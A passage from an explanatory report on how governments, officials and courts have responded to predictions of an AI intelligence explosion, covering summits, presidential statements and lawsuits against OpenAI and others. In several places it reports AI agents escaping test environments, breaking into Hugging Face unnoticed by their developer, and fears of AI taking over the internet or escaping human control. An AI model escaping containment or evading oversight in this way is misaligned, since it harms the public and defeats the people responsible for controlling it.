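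ITPro's headline is too strong, since the scientists were judging the research of their day and did not rule anything out permanently. Their reasoning also had a gap. They took slow progress by the few researchers who said they were working on AGI as evidence that it was remote, but the most general systems of the following decade came from mainstream deep learning, which JASON had correctly identified as the fast-moving part of the field.

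British parliamentary committees were similarly unexcited. In an October 2016 report on robotics and AI, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee considered general rules for the industry premature but called for a standing commission to examine the ethical and legal questions. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI wrote that many hopes and fears about the technology were "out of kilter with reality". It gave superintelligent machines as an example and considered the real risks more mundane, though still pressing. Ministers must reply to such reports but need not act on them. The Lords committee was mostly commenting on priorities, and someone who expected superintelligence in 2060 might have agreed with it.

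### Bletchley and the "extinction-level threat"

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 quickly changed the discussion. By September 2023, superintelligence had come up in congressional hearings and at a meeting of the UN Security Council, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an international affairs think tank.

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, and mentioned problems of control as a possible source.

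The declaration is a non-binding political statement. It contains no forecast and does not use the words "singularity" or "superintelligence". A minister who rejected Good's argument could have signed it out of concern about AI-designed weapons. It still marks a change from 2016, because governments now treated loss of control as a subject for diplomacy and commissioned the International AI Safety Reports.

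In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small American company, gave a much stronger warning in a report commissioned by the State Department. It wrote that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". Its staff had talked to more than 200 people, including government officials and employees of leading AI companies. The company recommended that Congress make it illegal to train models with more than a set amount of computing power.

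The company stated in the report that its contents did not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government, though some people wrongly cite it as the government's own finding. Like JASON's report seven years earlier, it was advice that a department had requested from outsiders. The two groups of advisers reached nearly opposite conclusions, and neither conclusion became policy.

### A doubter in Washington and an enthusiast in Brussels

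The next large summit took place in Paris in February 2025. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States did not sign the summit's joint statement, according to NewsDrum's *China slams Vance’s ‘authoritarian regimes’ jibe on accessing AI*. Vance did not say whether he thought an intelligence explosion would happen. A person can believe that superintelligence is near and still want their own country to build it first, and Sexton came close to saying so in a memo for Third Way a few months later.

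In August 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on social media that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said the doomers had predicted that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its competitors behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, several companies' models were clustered at about the same level.

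Sacks's post was personal and had no legal effect, but it is the most testable denial by any official in this history, because he named a prediction and compared it with evidence. He was right that no company had pulled away by the summer of 2025, but too quick to conclude that the underlying idea had failed. If several companies accelerate together, their models will stay close, so clustering is little evidence of how fast they are improving. Most forecasters also expected the take-off only after AI could do most AI research by itself, which it could not do in 2025. A year later, METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed.

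Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget in May 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but now expected it in 2026. In November dozens of scientists signed an open letter asking her to retract the statement. They said she was repeating AI companies' marketing and had no scientific basis for the date.

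Her remark changed no law, but it mattered more than most speeches because she was explaining how the EU should plan its spending. The signatories objected to her evidence, and their objection would stand even if her forecast came true, because a company's expectations for its own product are not independent support. It is nearly impossible to settle whether the forecast did come true, because "approach" and "human reasoning" are both vague. By the end of 2026, AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but it still made mistakes on tasks that any competent assistant gets right.

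### Trump, from "hoax" to "guardrails"

Before Trump called AI risks a "hoax", his administration had acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. On 2 June 2026 he signed an executive order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which rejects burdensome regulation but states that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations". The government had also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

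On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, citing AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Altman and Musk supported him. Two days later Trump responded on social media that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" and everything else bad about AI was a hoax. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that he also said "the robots will not be taking over" in a phone call that Jensen Huang put on speaker at a technology conference.

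These are statements by a head of state, but they changed no rule. They deny that AI will escape human control and do people great harm. Trump did not discuss whether AI can improve itself, so his posts leave most of the singularity argument untouched. He offered four reasons, and all of them are about the people giving the warnings or about what to do in response:

- No industry's leaders, he wrote, had ever asked for regulation that could bankrupt them.
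- The government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, a remark reported in The Straits Times' *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*.
- The only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president.
- China alone was happy about the alarm.

The first reason, if anything, supports the people he was attacking, because executives who ask for costly rules are speaking against their own interest, unless the rules would hurt smaller rivals more. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. AI-related shares fell around the world on the day of Trump's posts.

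The second is a real argument against new laws, but it assumes there is something to control, and prosecutors usually act after the damage is done. The last two are about politics.

The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Trump had a personal financial interest in AI. According to his disclosures for 2026, he had spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle.

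Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump ordered the government to call AI "Super Intelligence". He had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake, according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires federal agencies to use the new term in their letters, websites and reports but does not change any statute.

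For now, Trump's order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. It also does not claim that superintelligence exists in the usual sense of AI far more capable than any person. The statutory definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, which includes spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition reflecting the abilities of the most advanced systems. Until Congress or the president adopts one, an American official who praises the country's lead in superintelligence may be talking about ordinary software, and researchers who use the word for something that does not yet exist will need to say so.

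On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The task force can advise and coordinate but not regulate. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that Clayton said it would have 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. "The risk of not being first is high," he said. But he had also called AI both an opportunity and a threat, and said that with such a thing "you better get your arms around it", as quoted in Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

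By November the task force was working on a danger that Trump, its creator, had seemed to dismiss. Its members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks by AI, after autonomous agents had escaped from several companies' test environments. IBTimes UK presents this as a contradiction of Trump's remarks, but it is only a partial one. Believing that agents will hack into companies is consistent with believing that they will never take over the world, though not with believing that "all other things bad" about AI are a hoax.

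Trump himself sounded different that month. Asked on CBS's *60 Minutes* whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, he said the risks were manageable and "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. His opponents had just won the midterm elections, and he said he was ready to work with them on safeguards, Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports.

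On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has him opposing any form of "globalist regulation", while Hindustan Times has "robust regulation". The first wording rejects international control but leaves room for strict American laws. The second would also rule out such laws, which would be hard to reconcile with the *60 Minutes* interview. In both versions he went on to oppose anything that would control or stifle the technology.

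Trump changed his position on policy between September and November, from saying that a good president was a sufficient guardrail to tolerating some rules, but his view of the prediction may not have changed. He did not withdraw the word "hoax", and he never said which bad elements he had in mind.

### China and the United Nations

China's leaders have neither dismissed nor forecast a loss of control over AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". He also called for a global framework for governing AI, with an important role for the UN, and objected to countries stretching the idea of national security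 too far. The speech is authoritative guidance for Chinese officials, but it is not law. It does not commit Xi to believing in an intelligence explosion, since a government may want emergency plans for many kinds of failure.

In September, Amodei published an essay that called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Asked about the essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". He was objecting to the treatment of China as an enemy, and his words resemble Trump's "hoax" only out of context. The state-run *Global Times* likewise attacked the essay as a Cold War playbook.

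Trump's claim on *60 Minutes* that China "has no guardrails" is wrong. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI that could sway opinion. The rules mainly govern content and do much less to address the risk that an AI might escape control. The two governments have found a little common ground on that risk. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for urgent AI incidents, according to 24hod.sk's *Trump odmieta medzinárodné regulácie AI. Bojí sa, že ohrozia jeho superinteligenciu* (2026), although Trump said later that month that he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology.

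Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the absence of global rules an enormous risk. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He cannot impose such a framework, and Trump had rejected international regulation four days earlier. Countries could prepare in the way Guterres asked without agreeing on whether a singularity is coming.

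The official statements differ in force as well as in content, and few of them deny that an intelligence explosion could ever happen.

| Statement | Force | What it says about the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Official view, not binding | AGI is decades away; an explosion may be impossible |
| JASON, 2017 | Outside advice | Existential fears are uninformed; AGI research is small and slow |
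| House of Lords committee, 2018 | Parliamentary advice | Fears of superintelligence distract from real risks |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Political agreement among governments | No forecast; catastrophic harm is possible |
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | Outside advice | At worst, a threat of extinction |
| Sacks, 2025 | An adviser's social media post | The predicted rapid take-off has not happened |
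| Von der Leyen, 2025 | Political speech | AI will approach human reasoning in 2026 |
| Xi, July 2026 | Guidance to officials | No forecast; AI must stay under human control |
| Trump, September 2026 | A president's social media posts | AI will not take over or destroy humanity |

### Should governments set the prediction aside?

In September 2023, as Britain prepared for the Bletchley summit, Carnegie urged governments to be cautious about claims that superintelligence was just around the corner, calling them speculative and technically disputed. It warned leaders who were considering a new international agency that the idea rested on many uncertain assumptions. It also noted that the British had built their summit around "safety", a word often linked with superintelligence, rather than privacy, democracy, jobs or a fair distribution of AI's benefits. Ministers have limited time and money,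 so a government that prepares for an event that never comes may neglect people existing systems are already harming.

That argument requires only that the chance of the prediction coming true is small, or that officials can do little about it yet. It was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because AI then contributed little to its own development and no agents had broken out of a laboratory.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* supports the Paris summit's shift away from existential risk and recommends that policymakers give most of their effort to more urgent problems. It also argues that it is crucial for them to understand the larger threat as AI becomes more general. This division of labour is sensible if someone is actually assigned to study the larger threat.

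The main reply to Carnegie is that governments might not have time to respond. Obama assumed that people would see AGI coming and act. But an intelligence explosion is by definition fast, and there is no agreed measure that would show when one had begun. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. If an explosion compressed years of progress into months, a legislature that waited for clear proof before starting work would finish long after the event.

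Governments do not usually wait for proof of a danger before guarding against it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of a city that builds to withstand earthquakes even though it does not expect one. The reasoning is that a safeguard is worth having if it costs less than the potential harm multiplied by the reduction in the chance of that harm. Amodei put the possible damage from agents taking over the internet at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. If the figure were $500 billion, a $1 billion safeguard would break even by lowering the chance of that damage by 0.2 percentage points.

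Sceptics have a good objection to the most extreme use of this calculation. Human extinction would be so great a harm that almost any probability of it, even an invented one, seems to justify almost any expense. Geologists can use past earthquakes to estimate how often they strike a city, but there has never been an intelligence explosion, so its probability is largely a matter of judgement. Hagemann's complaint in 2016 that no one could quantify the risk still applies here, though it is also a reason to doubt anyone who is confident that the risk is negligible.

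Safeguards can also do harm. Clayton and Trump fear that restraint would give China the lead, and a government that slows its own companies because of a false alarm may not regain that lead. Altman responds that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that he needs the government's help to coordinate with other countries. Amodei also thinks that slowing down worldwide will require China's cooperation, but he wants to deny China the best chips. Beijing's reaction suggests that it will be hard to do both.

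Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which measure is under discussion. The 2016 council's test, whether a measure would be worth taking if the fears turned out to be groundless, is still useful here. Requiring companies to report when an agent escapes passes easily, because the reports would help against ordinary hackers. An emergency channel between Washington and Beijing also passes. A halt to training the most powerful models would fail, so anyone who proposes one has to argue that an explosion is likely enough, and near enough, to justify it. By late November, Trump's administration had not announced even a reporting requirement, and its task force was still discussing ways to encourage reporting.

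## What have courts said?

People who thought governments were doing too little about AI also went to court. Since 2024, American judges have rejected several arguments about AI catastrophe for reasons that would apply even if the predictions of catastrophe were true. For instance, one plaintiff could not show that he personally faced an imminent injury, and one expert witness relied on other people's estimates.

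### Two attempts to stop OpenAI

In May 2024 a federal judge in northern California dismissed *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. The judge granted that AI "may well give rise to grave concerns for society" but thought the complaint included policy grievances that federal courts are not suited to resolve. The judge wrote that the plaintiffs needed to understand that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". That remark is about the role of courts, so it doesn't show whether the judge thought superintelligence was near. Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii quoted it with approval in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

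Tamlyn Hunt, the plaintiff in that case, is a public-policy lawyer who lives in Hawaii. He wrote in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he had spent two years asking state legislators to create an office of AI safety, but that the bills had died early. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI, representing himself. He wanted the court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company took safety measures it had once endorsed, such as spending 20 per cent of its computing resources on safety research.

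Hunt sued under state law, including the law on defective products and on public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. But he sued in federal court, which can hear state-law claims when the two sides come from different states, so he had to show standing under Article III of the US Constitution. Standing requires a concrete and personal injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a court order is likely to remedy. The rule keeps federal judges from deciding disputes in which the plaintiff is only a concerned bystander.

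Otake first found Hunt's allegations of injury too speculative, because a plaintiff who wants to prevent a future harm must show that it is "certainly impending". She emphasised the hedges in his complaint: professional jobs *could* disappear, tourism faced *potential* disruption, and AI *may* misrepresent Hawaiian culture. Each harm depended on a long chain of possibilities, and she thought the economic and social harms too general to be concrete.

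Hunt also described warnings from AI industry leaders of much worse harm. Otake did not assess whether those warnings were right, but they would have had trouble meeting her test. A one-in-five chance of AI causing a catastrophe within ten years, for example, would be ample reason for a government to act, but the harm would not be certainly impending. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of injury instead, which might help a plaintiff who had good evidence for such a figure.

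Otake also found that Hunt had no personal stake. Citing decisions of Hawaii's supreme court, Hunt argued that his expertise in AI safety and his long campaign set him apart from other residents. Otake replied that federal courts apply a stricter rule, under which expertise gives nobody a right to sue. The need for a personal stake is a problem for people who fear human extinction, since extinction would injure every possible plaintiff in the same way. A widely shared injury can still count. If a factory poisons a thousand people, for example, all of them can sue. But each must show that the harm reaches them individually, and Hunt had written mainly about Hawaii's economy, culture and politics.

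Even a well-documented injury would not have been enough, because Otake could not see how the order Hunt wanted would remedy it. Other companies with similar AI systems could have kept operating in Hawaii. The order would have done even less to prevent a loss of control, because an AI that escaped from a laboratory in California could reach computers in Hawaii whether or not people there could use ChatGPT.

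Hunt compared his case with *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases although nobody knew how much the rules it wanted would reduce global warming. Otake answered that Congress had authorised that kind of challenge, and that a plaintiff with such a right need not meet all the normal standards of remedy and immediacy. By her reasoning, Congress could make suits like Hunt's easier by passing a similar law for AI.

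OpenAI had given a broader reason to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), the company argued that Hunt was raising policy issues, which the court could not resolve without weighing competing interests across society. US courts call such matters political questions and leave them to Congress and the president. Hunt replied in Scientific American that he was not comfortable leaving AI to this president or this Congress, because they had done nothing to regulate it.

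Otake did not decide that argument because the case had already failed for lack of standing and a revised complaint might make the question irrelevant. If she had agreed with OpenAI, better evidence of injury could not have saved a later version of the suit. She reached her conclusion while accepting Hunt's factual allegations as true, and she noted that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries some risks. OpenAI therefore won without trying to persuade her that its technology was safe.

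The judge allowed Hunt to revise four of his five claims. The fifth concerned Hawaii's duty to protect its natural resources, which does not bind a private company. Hunt filed an amended complaint and again asked for an order against AI in the state. On 9 October the judge told OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). Within a week, the company answered that possible future harms are not injuries and that stopping OpenAI alone would not remedy them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). The same objections had defeated Hunt's earlier complaint.

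### What the jury could hear in *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million when it was a non-profit. He accused the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable purpose and enriching themselves. He also sued Microsoft for helping them, and wanted the defendants to give up a total of $134 billion.

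His lawyers planned to call Stuart Russell of Berkeley as an expert on AI safety. Russell had prepared four opinions. The first two were that AI is a powerful and transformative technology, and that it presents substantial risks unless people make progress in understanding and controlling it. The other two were that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks, and that these risks could become catastrophic if nobody adequately addresses them. OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude his testimony.

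At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell put the risk to humanity's existence at 1 to 3 per cent a year over ten years, Local News Matters reported. Compounded over the decade, that is a risk of about 10 to 26 per cent. The lawyer argued that Russell's figures had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that the risk existed.

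Gonzalez Rogers ruled on 25 March in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She found Russell well qualified, after nearly fifty years of studying AI, and let him testify about AI's power, its risks and the incentives to build AGI. She excluded his opinion on catastrophe. The extinction probabilities he cited came from other people, and Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own. Courts generally exclude second-hand statements like these as hearsay, because nobody can cross-examine the people who made them, and an expert may not simply pass them on. She also thought an opinion relying on unsupported figures was much more likely to prejudice the jury unfairly than to help it decide the case.

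Her criticism is fair, because a probability of extinction that no witness will defend is weak evidence, however eminent the person who first suggested it. But she was criticising particular estimates and how they reached the court. Her criticism would not apply in the same way to an estimate whose author testified and explained the reasoning, although a judge might still worry about its effect on jurors.

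Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again on 30 April, before the jury came in. "We all could die because of AI," he told Judge Gonzalez Rogers, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). "There are risks, sure," she replied, but she said the trial was not about them. She added that a federal court might one day hold such a trial. She also suspected that plenty of people did not want to put the future of humanity in Musk's hands.

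According to NTD, the judge also said that Russell could testify "to the risks I've found credible". If the quotation is accurate, this remark matters more, because taken literally it means that she had considered whether extinction was a credible risk and decided that it was not. The Associated Press account, in ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), confirms that she told the lawyers this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", but does not include the remark about credibility.

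NTD's wording may be unreliable. Its article gets the judge's name wrong in the first sentence and quotes her complaining that Musk "is eviscerating a company" in the same field as OpenAI. The Associated Press has "creating", which makes much more sense. In her written order, Gonzalez Rogers found the probabilities unsupported, but she did not find that extinction was impossible or even unlikely.

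She would not allow the word "extinction" in Russell's testimony, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, but Musk testified that he had feared AI "could also kill everyone" when he helped to found OpenAI. He also said it would be smarter than any human as soon as the next year. The jury therefore heard the most alarming claim from a businessman with a rival AI company rather than from the scientist who had studied the subject.

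ABC News reports that Russell told the jury about discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis. He also said that the first company to develop AGI would have a big advantage and a growing lead over everyone else. Many believers in an intelligence explosion expect this too, so the judge had not excluded all testimony related to the prediction.

None of this affected the verdict. In *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers had said the jury would decide whether Musk had brought each claim in time. In May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once, and the claim against Microsoft failed with the others.

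Molo called the decision "technical" and planned to appeal. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation, told Local News Matters that the case had "ended on a calendar" without resolving any of the questions it was supposed to resolve. The singularity was not one of those questions, and even a complete victory for Musk would have established only that OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments.

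### A padlock and the necessity defence

Wynd Kaufmyn wanted to argue to a jury that AI's dangers excused a crime. On 22 February 2025, she and other members of the protest group Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, then sat down in front of it. Police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*.

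Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported on the day she was due in court that her lawyer planned to argue necessity. This defence excuses an illegal act if the defendant committed it to prevent a more serious harm. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard could rely on it. In California the defendant must prove, among other things, that there was an emergency, that no adequate legal alternative existed, and that the act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided. The defendant's belief that the act was necessary must be reasonable as well as sincere.

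Kaufmyn's lawyer had subpoenaed Altman, hoping he would provide evidence of the danger. Altman had once described the worst outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us", and Kaufmyn cited such statements among her reasons for the blockade. The court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, but she hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed the defence.

In 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn, who was 68, of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Sentencing was due on 22 June. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the verdict rejected the notion "that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her announcement does not mention the necessity defence, so it is unclear from it whether the judge let the jurors consider that defence.

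The conviction is poor evidence against the prediction, whether or not the judge allowed the defence. If the judge kept it from the jurors, they had no reason to consider how dangerous AI might be. If the judge allowed it, they could have thought extinction entirely possible and still convicted her, because she could have protested on the pavement or because padlocking one door would not have helped prevent extinction.

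The emergency requirement has much the same effect as the "certainly impending" rule in Hunt's case. Both suit a danger that people can see coming, such as a fire, but are much harder to apply to an intelligence explosion, which might happen too fast for a trial.

### Machines as authors, inventors and confidants

Judges have also commented on machine intelligence in cases unrelated to catastrophe. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture that he said his "Creativity Machine" had made by itself. A federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026.

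Judge Patricia Millett, writing for a unanimous court, held that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright. She acknowledged that people might someday build much more capable machines, such as Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Data might be worse than ChatGPT at poetry, she wrote, but his intelligence is comparable to a person's. She thought Congress and the Copyright Office would have time to deal with such machines when they arrived.

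Millett's comparison implies that human-level AI is fiction for now, but not impossible. Waiting does little harm in copyright law, where the worst result might be a few years of uncertainty over who owns a picture.

Michael Hiltzik, a Los Angeles Times columnist, discussed Thaler's defeat and another recent ruling in his column *In two new court cases*. He wrote that the judges had effectively declared that AI bots are not human and that their output does not deserve to be treated as the product of human intelligence. In the headline, this became the stronger claim that judges had found AI to lack human intelligence. But Millett did not have to measure the intelligence of Thaler's machine, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine was the picture's author, which was enough to decide the case.

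The other ruling concerned Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with looting $150 million from a financial company. He had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help plan his defence, and his lawyers argued that the exchanges were confidential. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff disagreed. He wrote that confidentiality between lawyer and client requires a trusting human relationship, and that none exists, "or could exist", between a user and a platform such as Claude.

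Rakoff based "could exist" on legal status, not on a prediction about what machines will never do. Claude is not a lawyer and has no professional duties to a client, and Anthropic's terms allow the company to disclose what users type. Under the same rules, Heppner would have lost the argument even if Claude were superintelligent.

Courts outside the United States have faced similar questions because Thaler also applied for patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that only a person can be an inventor under British law. Lord Kitchin explained that the court did not have to decide whether the law should cover inventions by autonomous machines, which was a question of policy.

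An Australian judge, Jonathan Beach, had reached the opposite result in 2021. He said that people are created and also create, and asked why their creations should not create too. A larger panel of the same court overturned his decision in 2022. Beach's remark fits Good's argument better, since that argument depends on machines that can invent, but he too was interpreting the word "inventor" in a statute and made no forecast.

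### The turn to state courts

In 2026 state governments began asking their own courts to restrict AI development. Florida sued OpenAI in June, after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a deadly shooting at Florida State University. On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

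Uthmeier drew much of his evidence from the industry's warnings. He quoted Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, who accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that he also quoted Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. OpenAI's leaders had said that governments needed to act, so Uthmeier presented his motion as the answer to their "cry for help".

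OpenAI had tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida may still struggle to get an effective order. Tom's Hardware points out that the state law behind the motion provides for orders that apply throughout Florida, but OpenAI is based in California. The state judge had not ruled on the motion by mid-November.

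In October another eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They mainly allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, self-harm and violence. But they also want courts to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show they are aligned with human values, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. A judge who granted this would have to decide what counts as a self-improving model, which AI researchers disagree about, and what would prove that one was aligned. The states could win damages for harm to users without any court deciding either question.

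California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismissed the "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI that the incident had evoked. He argued that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleged that the company missed signs that its agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

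Bonta attributed the attack to a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His case does not depend on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. He also has a legal reason to make the incident sound ordinary, since a company is easier to blame for an accident it should have foreseen.

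He wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the practices he is suing over, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

### The suit of 12 November 2026

Four days before Bonta sued, four non-profit groups filed a much broader case, also in San Francisco Superior Court. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They cite cyberattacks by AI agents and warn of a permanent loss of control. CBS News' *Anthropic,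 OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups also argue the danger could grow as companies rely on AI to build its successors without human intervention.

The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and can be used against practices that break other laws. They say the companies are creating a public nuisance, and cite both past incidents and possible future harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

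Unlike Hunt, the groups are in a state court. Article III limits only federal courts, so they do not have to meet the test that Hunt failed. State law alone does not give them an advantage, because Hunt also relied on state law and alleged a public nuisance.

The Unfair Competition Law itself does require a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The groups say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. In 2023, in a case against the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court held that such spending can be enough if an organisation was pursuing an existing mission and was not merely preparing to sue. A year later, the US Supreme Court ruled that an organisation cannot give itself federal standing simply by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

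The same expense might therefore give the groups standing in a California state court but not in a federal one. Their injury in the state court would be money they have already spent, so to have their case heard they would not need to show that a catastrophe was certainly impending.

They have two other advantages over Hunt. They have sued five leading companies, which partly answers Otake's objection that rivals would carry on, although developers in China and elsewhere still could. They can also point to actual attacks by AI agents in 2026, whereas Hunt wrote mostly about what might happen.

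The companies may try to move the case to federal court, as OpenAI did in Florida. But a federal judge who finds that the plaintiffs in such a case lack standing must normally send it back to state court, not dismiss it. So the standing argument that ended Hunt's first complaint might only return this case to the court the groups chose.

Executives' warnings could also count for more in this case than the second-hand probabilities in Russell's report, because courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it. The groups quote Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes very badly, and Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. But a judge could admit these statements and still find them unconvincing. Amodei's figure is a personal judgement, and even Hunt, who used the same Altman quotation, thought Altman was probably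 joking.

The size of the remedy is a harder problem for the groups. California judges can decline to issue an order under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to make complicated economic policy decisions that a legislature or agency is better placed to make. The companies could argue that ordering a halt to new AI models would require such decisions, which would raise the "town hall" objection from *Cousart* again in a state court.

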